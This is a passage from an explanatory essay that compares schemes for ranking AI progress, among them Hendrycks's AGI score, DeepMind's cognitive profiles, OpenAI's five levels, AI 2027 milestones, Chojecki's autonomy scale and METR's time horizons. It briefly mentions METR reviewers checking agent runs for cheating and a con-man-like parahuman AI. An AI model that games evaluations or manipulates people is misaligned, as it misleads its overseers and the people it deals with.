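| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
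| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user talked about yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
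| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing memories, which makes its profile jagged. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers often hide such gaps with workarounds they call "capability contortions". For instance, a model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of earlier conversations each time, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up, but a search engine can't retrieve a user's private history unless somebody has stored it there.

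The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only these two scores in August 2026. The 57% score belongs to a model from 2025, so it cannot be used to judge the leading systems of late 2026.

The method has an advantage over most benchmarks because it specifies tasks rather than a fixed list of questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions to catch a model that has memorised the answers. However, two evaluators may give the same model different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. Aguilera Briones also considers it a strength that psychologists drew up the domains before the argument about AGI began, so a developer cannot pass by picking only the domains that suit its model. But coping with unfamiliar conditions is different from covering ten domains, and the definition does not require it.

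I would expect the 100% mark to cause more trouble than it first appears to.

The "well-educated adult" standard describes a person who has mastered every tested ability, which requires far more than a degree. Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores from actual people, but many well-educated adults would presumably miss the standard by losing points somewhere, perhaps in music or calculus.

Hendrycks and colleagues also list dangerous or economically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Two examples are a system that can engineer a pandemic and one that can run a cyber campaign against a power grid. Neither has to be good at all ten domains, so the percentage should not be used as a general warning of danger.

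### How the choice of average decides the stage

Adding up ten domains is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the whole result to zero:

$$\frac{9 \times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\% \qquad\qquad \left(1^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

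If a regulator set the threshold for some stage at 80%, the same system would pass easily under the first average and fail completely under the second. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example, a system that scores 90% overall but zero in long-term memory storage. They say it would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

The choice of average doesn't affect their own threshold of 100%. No domain can score above 100%, so either average reaches 100% only when all ten domains do. The choice matters for any lower threshold, and for claims about how far a model has progressed toward 100%.

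| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in all ten domains | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The last two rows show that a modest improvement in memory storage would add three points to GPT-5's arithmetic mean but 54 to its geometric mean.

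Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs a place to store what one has learned. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$ and $n$ is the number of domains. When $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls towards 0, $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls further, the lowest score counts more. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

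Zeros would reduce the results to zero across half of the range, so Fourati replaces them with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, when the true value is zero. If he had used one hundredth instead, the mean would have been about 39%. The choice of replacement value therefore has a large effect on the reported mean.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because a mathematics test would have matched a much higher figure, and he uses a different benchmark for GPT-4. His objection to the arithmetic mean is still sound.

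*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes gates instead of averages. A system reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and tool use. Its score in each family is its lowest result on any set of tests in that family. This makes levels easy to interpret, because each one guarantees a minimum score in every family, but one badly designed test can hold a system back.

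Even when the averaging method is agreed and every domain counts equally, whoever draws up the list influences the score by deciding where to divide the domains. Three of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If those three were merged and the resulting eight domains counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 65% instead of 57%.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

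Burnell and colleagues, whose comparison with ordinary adults came up earlier as a test for AGI, avoid a total. They complain that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties of its own:

- perception, which takes in information from the senses or from text
- generation, which produces text, speech and actions
- attention
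- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse
- problem solving
- social cognition, which covers understanding other people and responding to them suitably

The last two are composites, because solving a problem or handling a social situation draws on several of the others at once.

This list overlaps only partly with the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. Memory is one faculty here instead of three domains. Metacognition and social cognition are each a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it separately. A slow system with a poor memory but good social sense would therefore do better on Google DeepMind's list than on the other.

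To evaluate a system, testers first give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private so that the system has not been trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

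Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten would do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on any faculty.

Half of the people in the sample are above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The real share is higher because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. So a system above the median in all ten would be more evenly capable than a typical adult.

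The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also want each score to include an uncertainty estimate, because the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. They have reasons to expect that each faculty matters in practice, but they do not yet have studies that prove it.

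A profile of scores across separate abilities is the most accurate way to report a system whose abilities are uneven, and it shows any score of zero. It is less convenient for assigning a stage, because someone still has to decide which profiles qualify.

### Breadth comes in degrees

"Levels of AGI" has six rows for performance but only two columns for breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind divide generality into five grades. Generality is one of four dimensions in their profiles of AI agents, along with autonomy, efficacy (how much effect the agent has on its surroundings) and the complexity of the agent's goals.

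Two columns, narrow and general, are too few to capture differences in breadth. Morris and colleagues say a fully self-driving car would probably be narrow AI, which puts it in the same column as the chess program Stockfish. But the car has to read signs, predict what a cyclist will do, plan a route and handle roadworks, while Stockfish only chooses moves. A system that did all the work of an accountant would be broader than the car but still far from general.

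Finer grades also matter for regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a regulator without grades of autonomy will apply the same rules to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight. The same reasoning applies to breadth. Without finer grades of breadth, a company that kept adding skills to a narrow product would stay under the rules for narrow AI until it crossed a single, poorly defined threshold.

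Counting tasks is still difficult with five grades. Translation between forty languages could count as one task or hundreds, so a system could look broader simply because someone divided its work more finely. But with more grades, a disagreement over the count is more likely to move a system by one step than to decide whether it is general at all.

### Which people, and with which tools

A system's percentile depends on who it is compared with. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues' sample includes adults without any special skill, so a program that plays the organ badly might outperform almost all of them, even if every trained organist plays better.

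Another problem with restricting the comparison to skilled people is deciding who counts as skilled. In chess, the group could be everyone who knows the rules or only those who play in tournaments, and a program at the 90th percentile of the first group might be near the bottom of the second. For rare skills, there may be too few people for a percentile to be meaningful. If only forty scholars can read an ancient language, nobody can measure the 99th percentile of their ability.

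The top of the scale is the least reliable part. "Superhuman" means better than every human, but testers can only compare a system with the people they have tested, and the best of them may be well below the best in the world. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their sample, but settled on the 99th percentile for their strongest profile because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

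Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people an AI system is compared with should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a driverless car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace. For a test of memory, the sensible choice is different. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches. Giving the human participants a search engine too would make the comparison fairer, but it still wouldn't test memory.

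## Stages defined by role, independence or kind of mind

Some schemes define stages by the job an AI system can take on, by how well it copes and improves without help, or by the kind of mind it has. These stages are easier to picture than performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but it is often harder to tell whether a system has reached one.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale at a meeting in July 2024, and a spokesperson described it to the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reports that executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels, considered them a work in progress and planned to share them with investors. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* gives one-line definitions of the levels from an OpenAI document.

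| Level | Name | Short definition | Detail in Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
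| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

The two descriptions of Level 4 require different things, since a chatbot that summarises the literature for a chemist aids invention without inventing anything itself.

OpenAI told its staff that it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. That autumn its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had "clearly" reached Level 2 with o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. He said the company used levels because the word AGI had become "so overloaded". In the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, a commentator plays these remarks and tries to check them. o1 did extremely well on the admissions test for American law schools. An early version scored only 7.7% on a benchmark of programming problems from scientific research, but the commentator thinks that benchmark would suit Level 4 better.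 Ordinary people still beat the best models on his own benchmark. Whether o1 was a "reasoner" therefore depended on the test used. Axios had already warned that "reasoning" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

Level 3 is harder to check than it looks, because working for several days means little unless the job is also difficult. An observer can watch how long a system works, but even a very simple program can check the price of a train ticket every hour for a week.

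### Whether the top levels are already superintelligence

Neither AGI nor ASI appears on the scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 5, Level 4 or an unannounced Level 6. She suspected that the vagueness suited the company, since its contract with Microsoft depended on AGI at the time.

A stronger objection is that the upper levels describe superintelligence under another name. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* described possible systems that exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations, which is very close to Level 5. In Bostrom's terms, an AI system that replaced such a corporation by combining many smaller intellects could be a collective superintelligence, and a Level 4 system whose inventions were beyond any human could be a quality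 superintelligence. Even Level 2 arguably qualifies as speed superintelligence, because a model that reasons like someone with a doctorate works much faster than that person.

The objection holds only for large organizations. An AI system that did all the paperwork, ordering and planning for a village bakery would hardly be superintelligent. A carmaker with tens of thousands of engineers, however, is close to the group that Genewein and colleagues use as their threshold for ASI. Level 5 covers both kinds of organization, so two observers could agree that a system had reached it but disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

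The order of the levels is also doubtful. People without doctorates run taxi firms, and most taxi firms never invent anything, so an AI system might do the work of an organization before it could innovate. It might also innovate first. AI has already helped to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but that does not show that it could run a taxi firm. Altman did give a reason for part of the order. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* reports that he expected reasoning models to make agents possible, and agents to lead to innovators. This engineering forecast could be right without making the levels a proper scale. AI News reports that he later predicted systems with "novel insights" a year before robots that do tasks in the real world, but the scale has no level for robots.

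### OpenAI's research intern and its proposed limits

OpenAI now talks less about reaching AGI at a single moment. According to The Decoder, the company now sees AGI as a continuous process, and Siegler quotes Brockman calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still sets goals in the form of jobs. Harvey (2025) reports in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that in October 2025 the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

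OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal on time. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

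These figures fit the definition, because an intern works under direction. However, the definition does not limit how much direction is allowed. A human intern can do the job with a supervisor stepping in once a day, but not if they need help every ten minutes. OpenAI made the judgement from its own measurements, and an outsider could not repeat it.

In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed something quite different. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company favours perplexity as the measure of progress and calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model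 predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the one that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four words. If that probability is one half, the perplexity is 2.

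Anyone with access to the model and an agreed text can calculate this number, which is a big advantage over "innovators". But the number does not show what jobs the model can do or whether it is dangerous. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is separate from how well the models predict text. Constantin adds that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers obey it.

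OpenAI reports that in August 2026 it moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The company has based its precautions on neither measure, and no role on the five-level scale would have triggered this move.

### The milestones of "AI 2027"

At the same 2024 event, Altman said that a system better than all of OpenAI at AI research would feel like an "important discontinuity", though he thought progress would probably still be a smooth curve. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, builds its stages around AI research. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research, and all four milestones arrive within about a year, starting in early 2027.

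| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, again faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher |
| ASI | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human |

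The order makes more sense here than on OpenAI's scale. Coding is part of AI research, and AI research is one of the cognitive tasks in the definition of ASI, so a system that reaches a later milestone can also do the work of the earlier ones. In the scenario, progress is fast because each milestone speeds up research, which brings the next one sooner.

Kokotajlo and colleagues define the superhuman coder by the number and speed of its copies. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. For every research engineer on staff, the copies would do as much coding as 900 top engineers. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays cannot be compared with this because it measures how long agents ran, not how much work they finished.

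In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model with a simpler first milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff. A company could test this milestone directly by taking its human coders off a project and seeing whether the work slowed, but outsiders would have to rely on the company's report of the result. The new model also predicted the full automation of coding years later than the group's earlier model had.

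The same revision gave ASI a clearer threshold. At virtually all cognitive tasks, an ASI must be twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. This is easy to apply in chess. If the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the world champion 2,850, an ASI would need 3,550. Most work has no such rating system, so the factor of two has no clear meaning when applied to lawyers or novelists.

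### A Kardashev-style scale for independence

Morris and colleagues describe autonomy by the role that people leave to an AI system. Chojecki (2025) aims to measure autonomy, along with a system's ability to improve itself, in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. He named his scale after the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can use.

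Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of predictions and economic output. Physical action is optional for software. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores into an index, $C$. He then measures self-improvement as the gain in the index for each unit of resources spent:

$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

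$R$ is the total cost so far, including computing time, fees for outside services and human operators' time. If the index rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while the agent spends ten units, $\kappa$ is 0.002 per unit.

Chojecki measures how much of an agent's gain comes from its own changes by comparing the agent with a frozen copy. In his example, an agent adds a new way of indexing its files and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The frozen copy's score rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so only 0.04 of the agent's gain is credited to the change.

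He adds two pass-or-fail tests. For "maintenance closure", a Level 2 system must keep at least 80% of its original index for seven days while testers change the software around it and nobody repairs it. For "expansion closure", it must find, install and use a new kind of tool, and do significantly better as a result. The testers then disable the tool, and the gain must disappear.

| Level | Main requirements |
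|---|---|
| 0: Fixed automation | Follows scripts, but fails after small changes |
| 1: Agentic language model | Uses at least three tools and succeeds at least 60% of the time after mild changes |
| 2: Self-improving AI | Keeps improving in at least one area for seven days and passes the maintenance test |
| 3: "Baby AGI" | Improves fast enough in several areas, remembers a project for 30 days, benefits from teamwork and passes the expansion test |
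| 4: Full AGI | Matches human professionals in every family of tasks, at a competitive cost, and keeps passing both tests |
| 5: Superintelligence | Beats teams of experts in every family of tasks and keeps finding tools and revising itself |

The two closure tests are the best part of the scheme, because an outside tester could run them and an agent that failed would plainly not be independent. The threshold for "fast enough" is less settled, since Chojecki lets whoever runs the tests choose the required value of $\kappa$, provided they publish it in advance. A lenient tester could therefore certify a "baby AGI" that a strict one would reject.

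Some of the formulas also give strange results. The index is a geometric mean, and systems at Levels 0 and 1 score zero for self-revision, so they all have an index of zero, whether they are simple scripts or agents that book flights.

The coordination axis has a worse problem, because an agent that does every task perfectly alone would score zero on it. Chojecki measures the share of the possible improvement that a system gains when several agents work together. If one agent scores 0.6 and the best team scores 0.8, the team has gained 0.2 of a possible 0.4, which gives 0.5 before any penalty for deadlock or pointless chatter. A perfect agent leaves a team nothing to gain, so it would miss the 0.5 that Level 3 requires and have an index of zero.

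At Level 5, a system must beat the experts by a statistically significant margin, but that margin can be small. Suppose the system outscores them by 0.01 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks. With 100 tasks, Chojecki's standardised margin is 0.5, below the suggested threshold of 2. With 2,500 tasks it is 2.5, and the same system meets this requirement. Level 5 has other requirements, but this one depends on the number of tasks as well as on how good the system is.

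### The claim that Level 3 leads to superintelligence

Chojecki also offers a theorem that a Level 3 agent will reach Level 5 in finite time. He assumes that the agent's rate of self-improvement keeps rising as it uses resources, that it never stops using them, and that it keeps passing the two closure tests. He also assumes that each of its abilities and its lead over human experts grow at some minimum rate until they reach the thresholds for the next level.

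Most of the conclusion follows directly from the last two assumptions. If an agent needs 0.9 in planning, has 0.7 and always gains at least 0.01 per unit of resources, it will reach the threshold within 20 units. The theorem assumes that gains don't stop before the threshold, but in real systems they might.

The assumption about the rate of self-improvement cannot hold as Chojecki states it. He requires the rate to keep rising no matter how many resources the agent uses, but the index has a ceiling of 1. An agent with an index of 0.6 that gained at least 0.01 per unit of resources would reach the ceiling within 40 units. No agent can satisfy the assumption indefinitely, so the theorem applies to no agent. If he limited the assumption to the period before Level 5, the theorem would be true but would add little to the assumptions about thresholds.

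### Hintze's four types

In 2016 the AI researcher Arend Hintze, then at Michigan State University, published a short article that divides AI into four types by what a system can represent. His scheme remains one of the most widely copied.

- Reactive machines respond only to the present situation. Deep Blue looked at the chessboard as it stood and chose a move, with almost no use of what had happened before.
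- Limited-memory systems also use the recent past. A self-driving car tracks the speed and direction of nearby cars for a while, but does not build up a lasting store of experience from them.
- Theory-of-mind systems would represent the thoughts, feelings and expectations of others, and adjust their behaviour accordingly.
- Self-aware systems would represent themselves and know about their own internal states.

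An engineer can check whether a system belongs to one of the first two types by looking at how it works, but these types do not rank systems by ability. Hintze classes AlphaGo as reactive, below a self-driving car, though AlphaGo plays Go better than any person and the car may drive no better than average.

It is harder to tell when a machine has reached the theory of mind stage. Psychologists test children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for the marble, a child who understands false beliefs says the basket. Chatbots usually answer correctly too, but the story appears in many textbooks, so a correct answer may show only that it was in the model's training data. New stories make a better test, but they still measure what the model predicts a character will do, whereas Hintze's definition concerns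 how the model represents the character's mind.

Self-awareness, as Hintze meant it, is much closer to consciousness than to a system keeping accurate information about itself, which a laptop does in a small way when it reports its battery level. There is again no agreed test for consciousness, so an observer could not tell when AI had reached his last type.

### Hall's series from hypohuman to hyperhuman

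In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall used Greek prepositions to name a series of AI stages. Hall explains in *Kinds of Minds* that hypohuman AI is below human level, and diahuman AI belongs to the period when AI crosses the range of human ability. Epihuman AI is just above that range, and hyperhuman AI is far above it.

"Diahuman" is a useful idea because it treats human level as a range. Hall avoided the term "human-equivalent" because computers' abilities were uneven, a pattern later writers call a jagged profile. Computers already played chess beyond human level but could barely read. In 2007 he thought that AI was entering the diahuman period, and that its central development would be systems that decide for themselves what they need to learn. He admitted that the period's limits were fuzzy, since it is hard to say which abilities matter.

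Two more of Hall's terms, parahuman and allohuman, describe kinds of mind at any level. A parahuman AI works closely with people and has a good model of how they think, which would make it an excellent teacher or con man. An allohuman AI has senses or motives different from ours, like Mr Spock or an intelligent ant. Hall's six terms are not a single sequence of stages, because a parahuman AI can become more capable without becoming allohuman.

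Hall compared epihuman AI to the ten cleverest people you know, with their egos removed and each copied a hundred times, so that a thousand very bright people work on one project. Hall also compared it to one very bright person given a thousand times as long. Such a system could read an average book in one second with full comprehension and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. It could stand in for a fairly large company, which puts it at about OpenAI's Level 5, but Hall did not think it could take over an established industry.

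A hyperhuman AI would be a thousand epihuman AIs "all tightly integrated together". That is equivalent to a million bright people, so the tens of thousands of experts in Google DeepMind's definition of ASI fall between Hall's last two stages. Hall expected one hyperhuman AI to be as productive as the entire human race. A million people are a tiny fraction of humanity, so nearly all of that productivity would have to come from how closely the parts work together. He offered little evidence that integration could raise productivity that much.

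An observer could check some of Hall's signs, such as how long a system takes to complete a college course. But speed alone is not enough, because a language model can process a book in seconds and it is still difficult to decide whether it has achieved "full comprehension".

### Kurzweil's epochs and Floudas's periods

An epoch describes a period of history rather than a machine, so a spam filter running in the age of superintelligence belongs to that epoch even though it is not superintelligent.

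The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and only the later ones involve AI. He defines the epochs by where information is stored and processed. Information is stored first in the structure of atoms (physics and chemistry), then in DNA (biology), then in patterns of brain activity, and then in the hardware and software of technology. In the fifth epoch, human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads beyond Earth and turns the matter of the universe into something that can compute.

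The first four epochs summarize the past, and it is easy to tell that each has begun. The start of the fifth is much less clear. Some people already have electrodes in their brains that let them move a cursor, but Kurzweil did not count a few patients as a merger of humanity with its machines. He linked the epoch to the singularity, a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life, and dated the singularity to 2045. An observer could not tell from that date how many people must merge with technology, or how thoroughly, for the epoch to have begun.

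*A Proposed Taxonomy for the Evolutionary Stages of Artificial Intelligence* (Floudas, 2024) covers a shorter span. Its names for the stages combine Greek prefixes with *noësis*, meaning intellect.

| Period | Time span | Defining events |
|---|---|---|
| Prenoëtic | Until about 2020 | Only biological species have intelligence |
| Protonoëtic | From about 2020 to AGI | Narrow AI is abundant and its uses spread |
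| Mesonoëtic | From AGI to superintelligence | Most human endeavour relies on AGI |
| Kainonoëtic | From superintelligence onward | Humans are no longer the dominant species |

Floudas wants the names to serve as shorthand, so that people can write "mesonoëtic trends" instead of "trends in the period after the creation of AGI". The names save words but must be explained. They also don't make the boundaries any clearer, because telling whether the Mesonoëtic has begun still requires telling whether AGI has arrived.

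The time spans also do not always match the defining events. AGI might exist for decades before most human activity relied on it, much as electricity existed long before most factories ran on it. A superintelligence under firm human control would start the Kainonoëtic by date, even though people remained in charge. The 2020 boundary also conflicts with Floudas's own examples of Protonoëtic AI, which include programs that mastered chess and Go. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional in 2016, both in his Prenoëtic. He expects scholars to argue over the date and refine it.

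### A popular list of seven stages

Magazines and video channels often publish longer lists, some with ten stages, ending in transcendent or cosmic AI. Huxley's *THE TRAJECTORY OF AI*, from an online almanac of philosophy, art and science, is a fairly restrained example with seven stages.

| Stage | What the list offers as a sign | Could an observer tell? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule-based systems | The system follows rules that people wrote | Yes, by inspecting the program |
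| 2. Context-aware systems | It remembers earlier interactions and uses them | Yes, by testing its memory |
| 3. Expert systems | It surpasses people in one field | Yes, if the field has a fair contest |
| 4. Thinking systems | It "imitates human thought processes" | No, the list gives no test or threshold |
| 5. AGI | It is indistinguishable from human intelligence and self-aware | Partly for ability, but not for self-awareness |
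| 6. ASI | It does all human tasks "but far better" | Only roughly, because "far" has no threshold |
| 7. Singularity | Technological growth becomes uncontrollable | Not by examining an AI system, since this describes society |

The first three stages have usable criteria, but each uses a different one: how people built the system, whether it remembers, and how well it performs. The stages do not form a sequence, since AlphaGo, an example of Stage 3, skipped Stage 2. It came six years before ChatGPT, an example of Stage 2, and cannot hold a conversation.

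Stage 4 is the weakest. Huxley attributes it to machine learning and deep learning, but AlphaGo and ChatGPT also use deep learning and are in lower stages. One example of Stage 4 is a system that can read a book and interpret the characters' motives. ChatGPT can do this, so it fits Stage 4 as well as Stage 2, where Huxley places it because it remembers a conversation.

Stage 5 adds self-awareness to AGI for no stated reason. A system could do every task on the list, from learning a language to proving a theorem, and still not qualify because nobody could establish that it was self-aware. Lists that make self-awareness a separate, later stage avoid this problem but still include no test for it. "Transcendent" and "cosmic" AI are even vaguer, since an observer would first need to know what the AI was supposed to transcend.

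## Whether AI progress comes in stages

Stages can be harmless labels. But anyone who uses them to forecast, plan or regulate also makes a claim about the world, which rests on four premises:

- A single scale can rank systems by ability.
- Some thresholds on that scale mark real changes.
- Systems pass those thresholds in a fixed order.
- Passing a threshold predicts effects on the world.

All four hold when ice is heated. A thermometer gives the scale. The ice always melts at 0°C before the water boils at 100°C, and a cook knows what to expect at each point. The AI systems of late 2026 are much less orderly.

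### One scale for ability

The best evidence for a single scale is that the leading models tend to improve at everything together. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that AI models can be ranked almost perfectly from weakest to strongest. The newest models from the largest companies are the best available at nearly every task, and few specialised models can beat them at anything.

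That line only compares models with each other, but most stage schemes compare them with people. Suppose a model scores 60 in mathematics and 20 in memory, its successor scores 95 and 30, and a person scores 50 and 80. The successor beats the older model at both, but neither model is simply above or below the person, because both score higher in mathematics and lower in memory.

Today's models have this kind of jagged profile. Genewein and colleagues list a research-level mathematical result from OpenAI, a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can break down in finite time. Yet OpenAI's agents still fail at much of the company's own engineering work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished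 model. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Ranking AI systems is also different from measuring the distance between them. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, whereas one point on a benchmark may stand for a tiny improvement or a huge one. Without equal units, a chart can show that a new model is better than the last one, but not that it improved by more than the last one did. This is a serious problem for any scheme that claims AI is "halfway" to a stage.

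### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress in units of time rather than in stages. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It reflects how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

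METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results:

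$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

- $t$ is the time the task takes a person.
- $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and $\beta$ is 0.69. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter, so the exponent is about −1.39 and the model's chance of success is 80%. METR would say the model has an 80% horizon of one hour.

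In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 167 hours, a working month, in less than ten months, but the curve would show no break at that point.

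The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as testers differed from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

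Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

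A horizon also does not guarantee success on shorter tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The most important limit is the choice of tasks. METR mainly tests software engineering, machine learning and computer security, using tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human testers start each task unfamiliar with the project, as new employees would. In other fields METR found similar growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

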